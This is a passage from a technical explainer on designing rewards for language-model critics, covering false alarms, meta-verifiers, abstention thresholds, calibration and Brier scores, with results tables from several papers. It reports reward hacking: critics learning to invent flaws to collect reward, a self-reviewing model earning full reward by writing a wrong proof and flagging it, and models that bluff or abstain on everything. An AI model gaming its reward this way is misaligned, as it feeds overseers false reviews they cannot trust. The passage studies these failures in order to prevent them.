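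This removes the main weakness of rewarding revised answers, but it makes a caught flaw worth up to 2 points and a correct clean verdict only 1. If *g* is again the chance of a repair, objecting is better when *p* > 1 / (2 + *g*). That threshold is 50% if the critic's advice never leads to a repair and 33% if it always does, so the incentive to object grows as the critic gets better at giving advice.

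Revisions are slow to generate, so the researchers first trained the critic with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then with both rewards for another 300. The table shows how many problems the answering model solved after one round of critique by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
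| Fine-tuned only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the reward for repairs because they separate its effect from that of longer training. The reward for repairs added 1.3 to 2.1 points. The verdict reward alone had already added 4.6 to 7.0 points to the fine-tuned critic's results. So rewarding verdicts can also improve the advice, perhaps because a critic has to examine a solution more closely to judge it correctly. This critic's average output length grew from about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to 3,500 during reinforcement learning.

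With a stronger reasoning model as the critic, adding the reward for repairs raised the result on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the results on the other two sets.

None of these figures shows how often the critics rejected correct solutions, but their ProcessBench scores give some indication. The score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on clean and flawed solutions, which is close to the lower of the two, so a critic that rejects every solution scores zero. Training raised the average score from 49.7 to 68.0 for the first critic and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the stronger one. But with its score of 67.6 on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, the stronger critic could still have rejected up to 49% of the clean solutions there.

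### Paying by what changes

A reward can also distinguish between keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one, and penalise the model for changing a right answer to a wrong one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for the model that receives criticism instead of the one that writes it. The model answers a science question, then answers again after a message that challenges its first answer, approves it or asks for a check. The researchers choose the message's tone at random, so the model can't use it to tell whether its first answer was right.

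| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Xu and colleagues reward keeping a right answer less than repairing a wrong one because they consider it desirable but "less informative than correcting an error". Their scheme still gives the model a stronger incentive to keep right answers, since keeping one earns 1.6 points more than spoiling it, while repairing a wrong answer earns only 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong. *Critique-RL*'s correction reward also gave a smaller reward for keeping an answer than for repairing one, but it had no penalty for spoiling a right answer, so keeping one earned only 0.2 points more than spoiling it.

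The small penalty in the last row encourages the model to reconsider wrong answers. With a penalty of 0.1, the model corrected its answer on 5.1% of questions, compared with 3.5% with no penalty. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. A heavy penalty for staying wrong gives the model an incentive to change its answer whenever it is unsure.

The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. The figures are averages over three sets of questions, in chemistry, biology and earth science.

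| Method | Questions repaired | Questions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward by what changes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With the weights in the table above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

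Rewarding the final answer increased the number of wrong answers repaired and the number of correct answers spoiled by about the same amount, so it had almost no net effect. The tuned weights mainly reduced the number of spoiled answers.

The full system, in the last row, has the highest accuracy, but it spoiled about 10% of the answers that were right at first, compared with 6% for the untrained model and under 4% for the version without the extra model. That version is the better choice for a developer who cares most about leaving good answers alone, even though it solves fewer problems. The three sets together appear to contain only about 620 questions, so one percentage point is roughly six questions and the differences are small in absolute terms.

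These weights would not be enough to train a critic. If they were applied to a critic based on what the answering model did, a false alarm that the model ignored would earn 0.6, the same as a clean verdict. Training the answering model to resist unfounded criticism would make this problem worse, because the model would ignore more false alarms. A developer who trains both models should therefore keep a separate reward for the critic's verdict.

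### Checking each flaw the critic reports

All of these schemes can reward a critic for a correct verdict even when its reasons are wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes this loophole in a critic of mathematical proofs. Experts graded each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The critic listed the problems it found and gave its own grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades, if its report had the right format.

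Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, so the experts grade it 0. A critic that misses this error but objects to a correct step can also grade the proof 0 and earn the full point. Training then reinforces the false objection. The critic can therefore learn to invent flaws without ever seeing a clean proof, and it may also invent them when it reviews one.

The three grades create another problem, because a critic that reports a minor error in a flawless proof and grades it 0.5 still earns half a point. Suppose the critic assigns a proof a 45% chance of being flawless, a 20% chance of having a minor error and a 35% chance of having a fatal one. A grade of 1 earns 0.55 points on average, and a grade of 0.5 earns 0.60. The critic therefore earns more by reporting a minor error, even though it gives a flawless proof the highest probability.

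The researchers' solution was a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the flaws a critic reports are real. They trained it in three steps:

1. They trained a first critic with the reward based on grades alone.
2. Experts read its reports and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported problems existed and justified the critic's grade for the proof.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier to predict the experts' grades.

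They then trained the critic again with a new reward:

reward = format × agreement with the experts' grade × meta-verifier's grade

Because the reward multiplies its three parts, the critic earns nothing if any of them is zero. With a sum, a critic could still earn a point for the right grade after inventing a flaw. The product also removes the half point for a made-up minor error in a flawless proof, as long as the meta-verifier detects that the error doesn't exist. In the example above, a grade of 0.5 would then earn at most 0.375 points, while a clean verdict would earn at least 0.45.

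The average quality of the critic's reports on separate proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the critic had just been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain may come from reports that the meta-verifier wrongly approves. Independent experts would have to grade the reports to settle this. The result also covers all proofs together and doesn't include a false alarm rate for the flawless ones.

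A meta-verifier can also be too strict. If it confirms only 70% of the real flaws that the critic reports, a caught flaw earns 0.7 points on average, while a correct clean verdict still earns 1. The critic then maximizes its expected reward by objecting only when the chance of a flaw is above 1 / 1.7, or 59%. This produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found less benefit from a meta-verifier. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to criticise solutions to mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. The solver revised each solution until the critic accepted it, for up to 20 rounds. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts only slightly increased the number of problems solved, and adding a meta-verifier had little effect.

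The experiment is not a close replication. Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have the original meta-verifier, and they measured solved problems instead of invented flaws. Few first attempts at such hard problems are clean, so the test also provides little evidence about false alarms. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a general-purpose model to do the job of a meta-verifier trained on experts' grades.

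### Models that check their own work

The main danger when a model reviews its own work is that it will approve flawed work, rather than raise false alarms. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also trained a model to write a proof and grade it in the same reply. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws in them.

The reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the model's review of it at 0.24. A flawless proof with a correct clean verdict therefore earned 1. A fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 if the model reported the flaws accurately, and 0 if the model claimed the proof was flawless.

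The larger weight on the proof matters because a model rewarded only for its review could get the full reward by writing an obviously wrong proof and saying it was wrong. Yang and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model only for judging its own solutions.

### Clean labels from repeated checks

A meta-verifier can also help to find new clean examples. As the model that writes proofs improves, its errors become harder to find and experts need longer to label each proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* automates the labelling as follows:

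1. The critic reviews each proof several times, independently.
2. Whenever a review reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The objection stands only if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the reviews with the lowest grade stand, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no objection stands in any review, the proof gets a grade of 1 and becomes a clean example.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

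The fourth step keeps proofs that the critic wrongly criticised, as long as the meta-verifier rejects the criticism. A filter that used only the critic would discard them.

Repetition reduces random errors. If one review has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight reviews all miss it 6% of the time and sixteen all miss it 0.3% of the time. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms an invented flaw in 20% of single checks, a majority of five checks does so only 6% of the time. Both calculations assume the errors are independent, so repetition doesn't help with flaws the critic can't recognise at all.

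This method replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper reports that the method's labels agreed well with experts' judgement. On problems from recent mathematics competitions, the proofs that experts accepted as complete had also passed all 64 of the final system's own reviews. A developer who copies the method should still have experts check a random sample of the proofs labelled clean, because nothing else would reveal a flaw that every review missed.

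### Checking where the flaw is

A meta-verifier needs expensive training data and can make mistakes that the critic learns to exploit. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems for images. Its critic decides whether an image matches its prompt and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. A simple rule then compares this box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

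If the image matches the prompt, a clean verdict earns the full point. If it doesn't, a clean verdict earns nothing, and a correct objection earns the overlap score for its box. An objection with a badly placed box therefore earns little, much as an invented flaw does under a meta-verifier.

The researchers compared the boxes with written explanations that a small language model graded. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on a test of visual judgement rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations. Scoring a box took about 0.02 milliseconds, compared with 20 milliseconds for an explanation.

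This reward discourages objections more when the critic locates errors imprecisely. If the critic's box is the same size as the error but covers only half of it, the overlap score is 1/3. If correct objections typically score 1/3, a correct clean verdict earns three times as much, so the critic should object only when the chance of a flaw is above 75%.

Zhang and colleagues found that training the two skills separately works better. In one task, the critic judges equal numbers of matching and mismatched images and earns a point for each correct verdict. In the other, it receives only mismatched images and earns the overlap score for its box. Accuracy rose to 68.0%. The researchers argue that under the combined reward, the critic learns about the position of an error only when its verdict is right, so a weak critic gets little practice at locating errors. Separate tasks also restore equal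 rewards for correct verdicts on clean and flawed images.

The gain of 0.9 points is small, and the test has no separate score for false alarms. A developer who uses this approach should give the two tasks clearly different instructions. Every image in the second task has an error, so a critic that confuses the tasks could learn to report an error in every image.

The same idea could work for text if experts have marked where the flaw is. A program could then check whether the critic named the right step of a proof or the right line of code. But a critic can point to the right line and still misdescribe the problem, and some flaws, such as a missing case, have no obvious location.

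### When every critique earns the same reward

A critic can't learn from even a well-designed reward if it never tries the right verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *RefCritic* both use GRPO, which provides no learning signal when every critique in a group earns the same reward.

A group of critiques helps training only if it contains both clean and flawed verdicts. If *q* is the chance that the critic gives a given clean output a clean verdict, a group of *n* critiques contains both with probability 1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With eight critiques, that probability is 83% when *q* is 20%, 34% when *q* is 5%, and 8% when *q* is 1%. The critic therefore rarely learns from the clean outputs that it almost always calls flawed, even though those are the ones on which it most needs to improve.

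When all eight critiques give a clean verdict, the group teaches nothing either, but then the critic already judges that output correctly.

Other rewards can break the tie, though not always in a helpful way. Suppose all eight critiques of a right answer raise false alarms, and the reward is 1 if the answering model's final answer is still correct after the critique and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the critic's false alarms less likely to change the answer, but no less common. *DeepSeekMath-V2*'s first reward, which has more than two values, is higher for a critique that reports only a minor error in a flawless proof than for one that reports a fatal error. This at least moves the critic towards a clean verdict.

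To deal with these outputs, a developer can sample 64 critiques instead of eight, which raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47% when *q* is 1% but takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to set aside the clean outputs that every critique objected to, write clean verdicts for them and fine-tune the critic on those verdicts before continuing.

As an alternative, Wu and Raghunathan's main method shows a copy of the critic the reference solution and trains the critic to match the probabilities that the copy assigns to each word. The critic can learn from these probabilities even if all of its own critiques give the same verdict. On problems that the solver got right sometimes, but less than 20% of the time, this training raised the share solved after 20 rounds from 20.6% to 27.4%. When the trained and untrained critics accepted the same share of solutions, the trained critic's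 clean verdicts were right three to five times as often. The method depends on correct reference solutions, since a wrong one would teach the critic to reject good work.

GRPO can also cancel a difference in reward between caught flaws and correct clean verdicts, because it usually subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight critiques reach the right verdict and the other four earn 0 points. If a right verdict earns 4 points, the average and standard deviation are both 2, so the right critiques score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a right verdict earns 1 point, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the scores are the same. A developer who rewards a caught flaw four times as much as a correct clean verdict would therefore get the same critic as one who rewards them equally.

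To keep the difference, the developer can leave out the division or multiply the scores by the costs afterwards. *Critique-RL* uses RLOO, a related method that compares each critique's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide. The thresholds in this section show which verdict each reward favours before any rescaling, so a critic trained with standard GRPO may lean less towards one verdict than the thresholds imply.

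### What each scheme pays

The table compares four behaviours under each scheme. The first three are responses to a clean output: a clean verdict, a false alarm that the answering model ignores, and a false alarm that makes the answering model spoil its answer. In the fourth, the critic objects to a flawed output but names an invented flaw, so the answer stays wrong. The table assumes that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, that a box around an invented flaw doesn't overlap the real one, and that proofs are either flawless or fatally flawed.

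| Scheme | Clean verdict | False alarm, ignored | False alarm, answer spoiled | Invented flaw in a flawed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for the right verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Costs of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mainly correction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Critique-RL*, second stage | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
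| Tang and colleagues, both rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *ReCrit*'s weights, applied to a critic | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.1 |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, grades only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with the meta-verifier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *OmniVerifier-M1*, combined reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first two columns shows how strongly a scheme discourages harmless false alarms. It is zero in every scheme that looks only at the revised answer. The last column shows the reward for an invented flaw. With penalties of 1 and 4, this reward is 0, but a miss loses 4 points, so the critic still gains by inventing a flaw. Only the last two schemes reward a clean verdict one point more than any false alarm and an invented flaw no more than a miss. Both need extra labels, either experts' grades of critiques or the marked positions of errors. A developer who has neither can start with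 the verdict reward on balanced data and have people check a sample of the critic's correct objections for invented flaws.

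## Letting the critic say that it cannot tell

Some outputs contain claims a critic can't check. A proof may cite a theorem the critic can't look up, or a program may call a function in a file the critic hasn't seen. A critic that can only object or give a clean verdict has to guess in such cases. If it can also abstain, it can report that it doesn't know whether the output has a flaw.

### What a reader can conclude from each report

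A clean verdict means the critic checked the output and found no flaw. An abstention means it couldn't tell whether there was one. An empty comment box could mean either of these, or that the critic crashed before it finished.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. In it, a critic's checks end in an apparent error, an unresolved doubt or nothing wrong. The table gives the critic's results on 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed.

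| What the reader sees | Flawed outputs | Clean outputs | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| "I can't tell" | 30 | 225 | 12% |
| A clean verdict | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| Silence, if the tool shows nothing unless the critic objects | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

Before the review, each output had a 10% chance of a flaw. A clean verdict lowers that to 1.6%, so a reader can usually accept the output. An abstention leaves the chance at about 10%, so the reader should check the output as if no critic had seen it. If the critic stays silent instead of reporting that it cannot tell, the reader doesn't know which 255 outputs need that check.

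A critic that cannot abstain must give a verdict even when it cannot tell whether a flaw exists. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calls such failures silent, because a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge still gives a verdict that looks like any other.

The fact-checker in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) labels each claim confirmed, refuted or uncertain and gives a short reason. The reason is especially useful when the label is "uncertain". A critic that writes "I can't verify step 4 because I don't have the cited theorem" shows the reader where to look.

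Experts' labels don't show when a critic should abstain, because an output is either clean or flawed even when the critic can't tell which. A developer can create some examples where it should abstain by removing evidence, such as a file that a program depends on. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tests fact-checkers by withholding evidence, but doesn't count every verdict they then give as an error, because a model may be able to answer from memory. For most outputs, the critic has to learn from the reward when to abstain.

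### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If the critic's more likely verdict has a chance *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. That is more than 0 when

*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The critic should abstain below this threshold. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the rule goes back to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best strategy for a classifier that can decline to classify a case for a fixed penalty.

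A critic that chooses between "flawed" and "clean" assigns at least 50% probability to the more likely verdict, so small penalties have no effect.

| Penalty for a wrong verdict (*L*) | Confidence needed for a verdict | Chance of a flaw at which the critic abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never |
| 3 | 75% | between 25% and 75% |
| 9 | 90% | between 10% and 90% |

*TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, points out that a common reward scheme (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) favors answering only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This can work for a model that answers open questions, because its best guess may have only a 20% chance of being right. But a critic with two verdicts never gains by abstaining under this scheme, because the likelier verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

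Other scoring rules have the same effect. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *τ* for a right answer, −*τ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at *τ*. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the threshold equals the reward for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses such a reward to control how often a model abstains.

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a guess is always at least as good. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this encourages models to bluff, and proposes that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) for mistakes. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

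A developer can also set different penalties for false alarms and misses. If a false alarm loses 3 points and a miss loses 9, the critic should object when the chance of a flaw is above 75%, give a clean verdict when it is below 10%, and abstain in between. These two thresholds replace the single threshold for objecting in the previous section. They leave a range for abstaining only if the product of the two penalties is greater than 1.

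### Critics that rarely abstain

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt is not enough to make a model abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer far exceeded the reward for a right one. Training models to reason may make this worse. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which such training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average.

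*Solving versus Verifying* also suggests a remedy, which is to ask a critic whether it has everything it needs separately from asking for its verdict. In the paper, a model received tax cases with added contradictions. When asked to calculate the tax, it ignored the contradiction and gave the original case's answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked to look for missing or contradictory facts, it flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Abstaining whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on unaltered cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

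Reinforcement learning can teach a model to adjust to a stated threshold, but an earlier attempt failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the division in GRPO described in the previous section, which cancelled the effect of the penalty's size in most groups. They removed the division, but the penalty then became a problem at high thresholds, since it is 9 points at 90% and 99 at 99%, and a few large penalties can destabilise training. They therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which doesn't change when abstaining is the better choice.

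As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, which was still 9 points short of the highest target. The model did much worse on a set of factual questions of which it could answer only about 5%, missing the requested accuracy by 38 points on average. These models answer questions rather than criticise outputs, but the same reward could let one critic serve users who tolerate different error rates.

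### Critics that abstain on everything hard

A penalty large enough to encourage a critic to abstain can also make it abstain too often. For example, suppose a critic is right about 90% of 400 easy outputs and 50% of 600 hard ones, and the penalty is 3. The table shows its average reward per output.

| Behaviour | Abstaining is free | Abstaining loses 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict on every output | −0.36 | −0.36 |
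| Abstains on every output | 0 | −0.40 |
| Gives a verdict only on easy outputs | 0.24 | 0 |

The critic does best by judging only the easy outputs, but it may not learn to. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when a model that answers every question loses points on average. Training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it answers well. As answers become rare, the model gets too little reward from them to reverse the trend. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also weakens, so it doesn't stop the decline.

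This failure is easy to overlook because the average reward rises towards 0, which looks like progress. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve after only ten training steps. The mathematical analysis covers simplified models, and in the researchers' single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model later began to answer again.

A small deduction for abstaining makes this less likely. If abstaining loses *k* points, the critic should give a verdict when its confidence is above (*L* − *k*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *k* = 0.4, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, and abstaining on everything becomes the worst option in the table. But if *k* = 1, the threshold is 50% and the critic has no reason to abstain.

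*TIAR* makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Abstaining scores 1 if all the model's other attempts at the question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. For a critic, this would penalise abstaining on outputs that it usually judges correctly. The method works only if some critiques in each group give a verdict.

A cap on abstentions is simpler once training is over. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Pietraszek's method, which minimises the loss from errors while keeping abstentions below a set share. With a cap of 20%, a critic reviewing 1,000 outputs could abstain only on the 200 it is least certain about. This suits a team that has time to check just 200, but the cap forces the critic to guess when a batch is unusually hard.

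To judge a critic that can abstain, a developer needs to know both its coverage (the share of outputs on which it gives a verdict) and its error rate on those outputs. A critic that always abstains makes no errors, but its coverage is zero.

### Getting a probability from repeated critiques

To abstain at the right point, the critic needs a measure of its confidence. A developer can ask it for a number, but the answers may be coarse. He and colleagues let a model state its confidence to any number of decimal places, but it used only multiples of 0.1. Confidence is still informative. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), it didn't match accuracy exactly, but more confident predictions were more often right, and "unknown" verdicts came with low confidence.

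The alternative is to use the share of repeated critiques that object, as in the section on clean examples. If 12 of 16 object, the estimated chance of a flaw is 75%. The typical random error in this share is about 22 percentage points with 4 critiques, 11 with 16 and 5 with 64, so halving the error takes four times as many critiques. In *Critique to Verify*, a solver abstains when too small a share of critiques supports its chosen answer.

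In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well disagreement between critiques reveals a critic's mistakes. Their critic reads a proposed change to a machine-learning program and predicts whether it will improve the result, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Finding out for certain requires training and testing the changed program, which takes a lot of compute.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3.5 on about 11,000 critiques, then used reinforcement learning on another 15,500 examples, split equally among the three outcomes. The larger critic predicted the outcome correctly 63.3% of the time, versus 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model that wrote the critiques.

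The critic writes 16 critiques of each idea. If at most three disagree with the most common prediction, the system accepts that prediction. If four or more disagree, the uncertainty is at least 0.25 and the idea goes to a real test. On the researchers' benchmark, this rule sent about 30% of ideas to a test, and those ideas included about 70% of the critic's errors.

If the critic judges 1,000 ideas and is wrong about a third of them, roughly its error rate on whether a change is an improvement, it makes 333 errors. Of these, 233 are among the 300 ideas it sends to a test. The other 100 are among the 700 predictions the system accepts, which gives the accepted predictions an error rate of 14%. Nearly all the critiques agree on those 100 mistakes. A stricter limit on disagreement would catch some of them, but not those on which all 16 critiques agree.

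The researchers then used the critic to train a model that proposes ideas. With a budget of 10,000 real tests, they could run about 110 training steps instead of 40, and the smaller model's average benchmark score rose from 19.6 to 25.2. The critic sent 36.3% of ideas to a test this time, so a threshold may produce a different workload on new data.

### Training a model to predict its own reliability

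A model can also learn to estimate its reliability in a single pass. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with BetaPRM, which scores each step of a solution by the chance that a solver continuing from there will reach the right answer.

The training data come from letting a solver continue from each step 16 times and counting how often it succeeds. A standard model learns to predict the observed share, even though another 16 attempts could give a different one. BetaPRM predicts two numbers: the chance of success, *μ*, and a concentration, *κ*, which is higher when the model is more certain of *μ*. Together they describe a range of plausible success rates, and training rewards the model for making the observed count likely. A narrow range in the wrong place therefore receives a large penalty. The width of the range is

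*σ* = √(*μ*(1 − *μ*) / (*κ* + 1))

A score of 70% has a width of 20 percentage points when *κ* is 4 and 6 points when it is 50.

The researchers used the scores to choose among 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems. Across four versions of the model, BetaPRM's choices were on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than a standard model's. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model, so the gain came from identifying which scores were reliable.

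In a second experiment, the system stopped generating solutions once one was reliably ahead, and otherwise directed its remaining effort to uncertain steps. This reduced the amount of generated text by 17% to 34% and slightly improved accuracy. Replacing the learned reliability estimate with one based only on the score lowered accuracy on every test.

This kind of reliability is most useful to a critic for deciding whether to check further. If the critic has to decide immediately, only the chance of a flaw affects its expected reward, so a firm 60% and a tentative 60% should lead to the same report. If it can run a test or look up a source first, checking is more useful for the tentative 60%, because new evidence is more likely to change that estimate.

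### Calibration and the Brier score

A critic is calibrated if its probabilities match how often flaws occur. If it gives each of many outputs an 80% chance of being flawed, about 80% of them should be flawed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast of an 80% chance of rain.

Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. If 10% of outputs are flawed, a critic that gives every output a 10% chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish flawed outputs from clean ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the probabilities separate the two groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a flaw and the outcome, which is 1 for a flawed output and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better.

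| Stated chance of a flaw | Truth | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | flawed (1) | 0.01 |
| 70% | clean (0) | 0.49 |
| 20% | clean (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Most of the score comes from the one confident mistake.

If the true chance of a flaw is *q*, a critic gets the best expected Brier score by stating *q*, so the score can serve as a reward. Che and colleagues recommend it as the remedy for models that abstain on everything. During training, their model always answers and states its confidence, and it is rewarded for both accuracy and Brier score. A confidence threshold for withholding answers is applied only when the model is in use. Because the model is never trained to abstain, it can't drift into abstaining on everything. In their experiments, this method improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

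Probabilities learnt from balanced data are too high where flaws are rare (see the section on clean examples). The next table shows the effect on a critic that is calibrated on balanced data and outputs either 80% or 20%.

| Stated chance of a flaw | Balanced data: flawed / all | Actual share | 10% flawed: flawed / all | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 / 500 | 80% | 80 / 260 | 31% |
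| 20% | 100 / 500 | 20% | 20 / 740 | 3% |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong verdict, the critic would object to all 260 outputs in the second set, and 180 of those objections would be false alarms. After the base-rate correction, it would abstain on these 260 and give the other 740 a clean verdict.

The Brier score is 0.16 on both sets, so it reveals this problem only when compared with a simple alternative. Stating 10% for every output would score 0.09 on the second set, better than the uncorrected critic. The corrected probabilities score 0.075.

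### Limiting the error rate with labelled examples

A developer can also choose the threshold directly from labelled examples. Badshah and colleagues built a judge for factual answers. It gives a verdict if it is confident. Otherwise, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if it is still uncertain. They set both confidence thresholds on a separate labelled set so that the error rate among the verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

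The calculation allows for luck in the labelled set. If a judge gets all 30 verdicts on that set right, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. After 59 verdicts without a mistake, the upper limit is just under 5%.

This guarantee assumes that the labelled examples come from the same source as the outputs in use, so it fails if the base rate changes. It also assumes that the thresholds are fixed in advance. Trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

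A critic can also meet the error limit while most of its objections are wrong, because the limit covers all verdicts together. Suppose a critic gives 950 clean verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and raises 50 objections, 30 of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 5%, but only 40% of its objections are right. A developer should therefore set separate limits for objections and clean verdicts.

### Setting the false alarm rate with a statistical test

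In one area, a critic can control its false alarms without any labelled examples. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, used a language model to criticise statistical models of scientific data. Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the data and the statistical model, then writes short programs that each measure a property the model might get wrong. One program compares how much radon readings vary in basements and on first floors.
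2. The system runs each program on many datasets simulated from the statistical model and on the real data.
3. It calculates the share of simulated datasets whose result is at least as high as the real one. If the share is very small, the statistical model probably doesn't explain that property.
4. It reports only the differences that pass a chosen significance level, after correcting for the number of tests.

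Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent tests at a 5% level, a flawless model would receive at least one objection 71% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 24, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

In experiments where the researchers knew whether the statistical model was right, the false alarm rate closely followed the level they had chosen. In another experiment, they left the floor of the building out of a model of radon levels. Of 20 proposed criticisms, 5 passed the test, and 4 of those identified the missing factor. A language model without the test made generic suggestions, which often led to irrelevant factors being added.

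The test controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. If it finds no significant differences, the statistical model may be right, or there may be too little data to show what is wrong with it. A careful critic would report that no flaw exists only if there were enough data to reveal a flaw that matters, and would otherwise say that it cannot tell.

Developers can use such a test only if they can simulate what the data would look like if nothing were wrong. They can do this for many statistical models and scientific simulations. The researchers tested only Bayesian models, which use probabilities to describe both the data and the uncertainty about their causes. Proofs, essays and ordinary programs have no built-in way to generate random flawless versions, so a critic has to rely on labelled examples.

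## Testing the critic on clean outputs

A developer tests whether a critic has learnt to report that no flaw exists by giving it clean outputs it hasn't seen and counting its objections. The test also needs flawed outputs, because a critic that never objects would score perfectly on the clean ones.

### Why recall needs the false alarm rate beside it

Any critic can reach high recall by objecting more often. One that objects to a random 60% of outputs will catch 60% of the flawed outputs and raise false alarms on 60% of the clean ones. A critic is informative only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false alarm rate.

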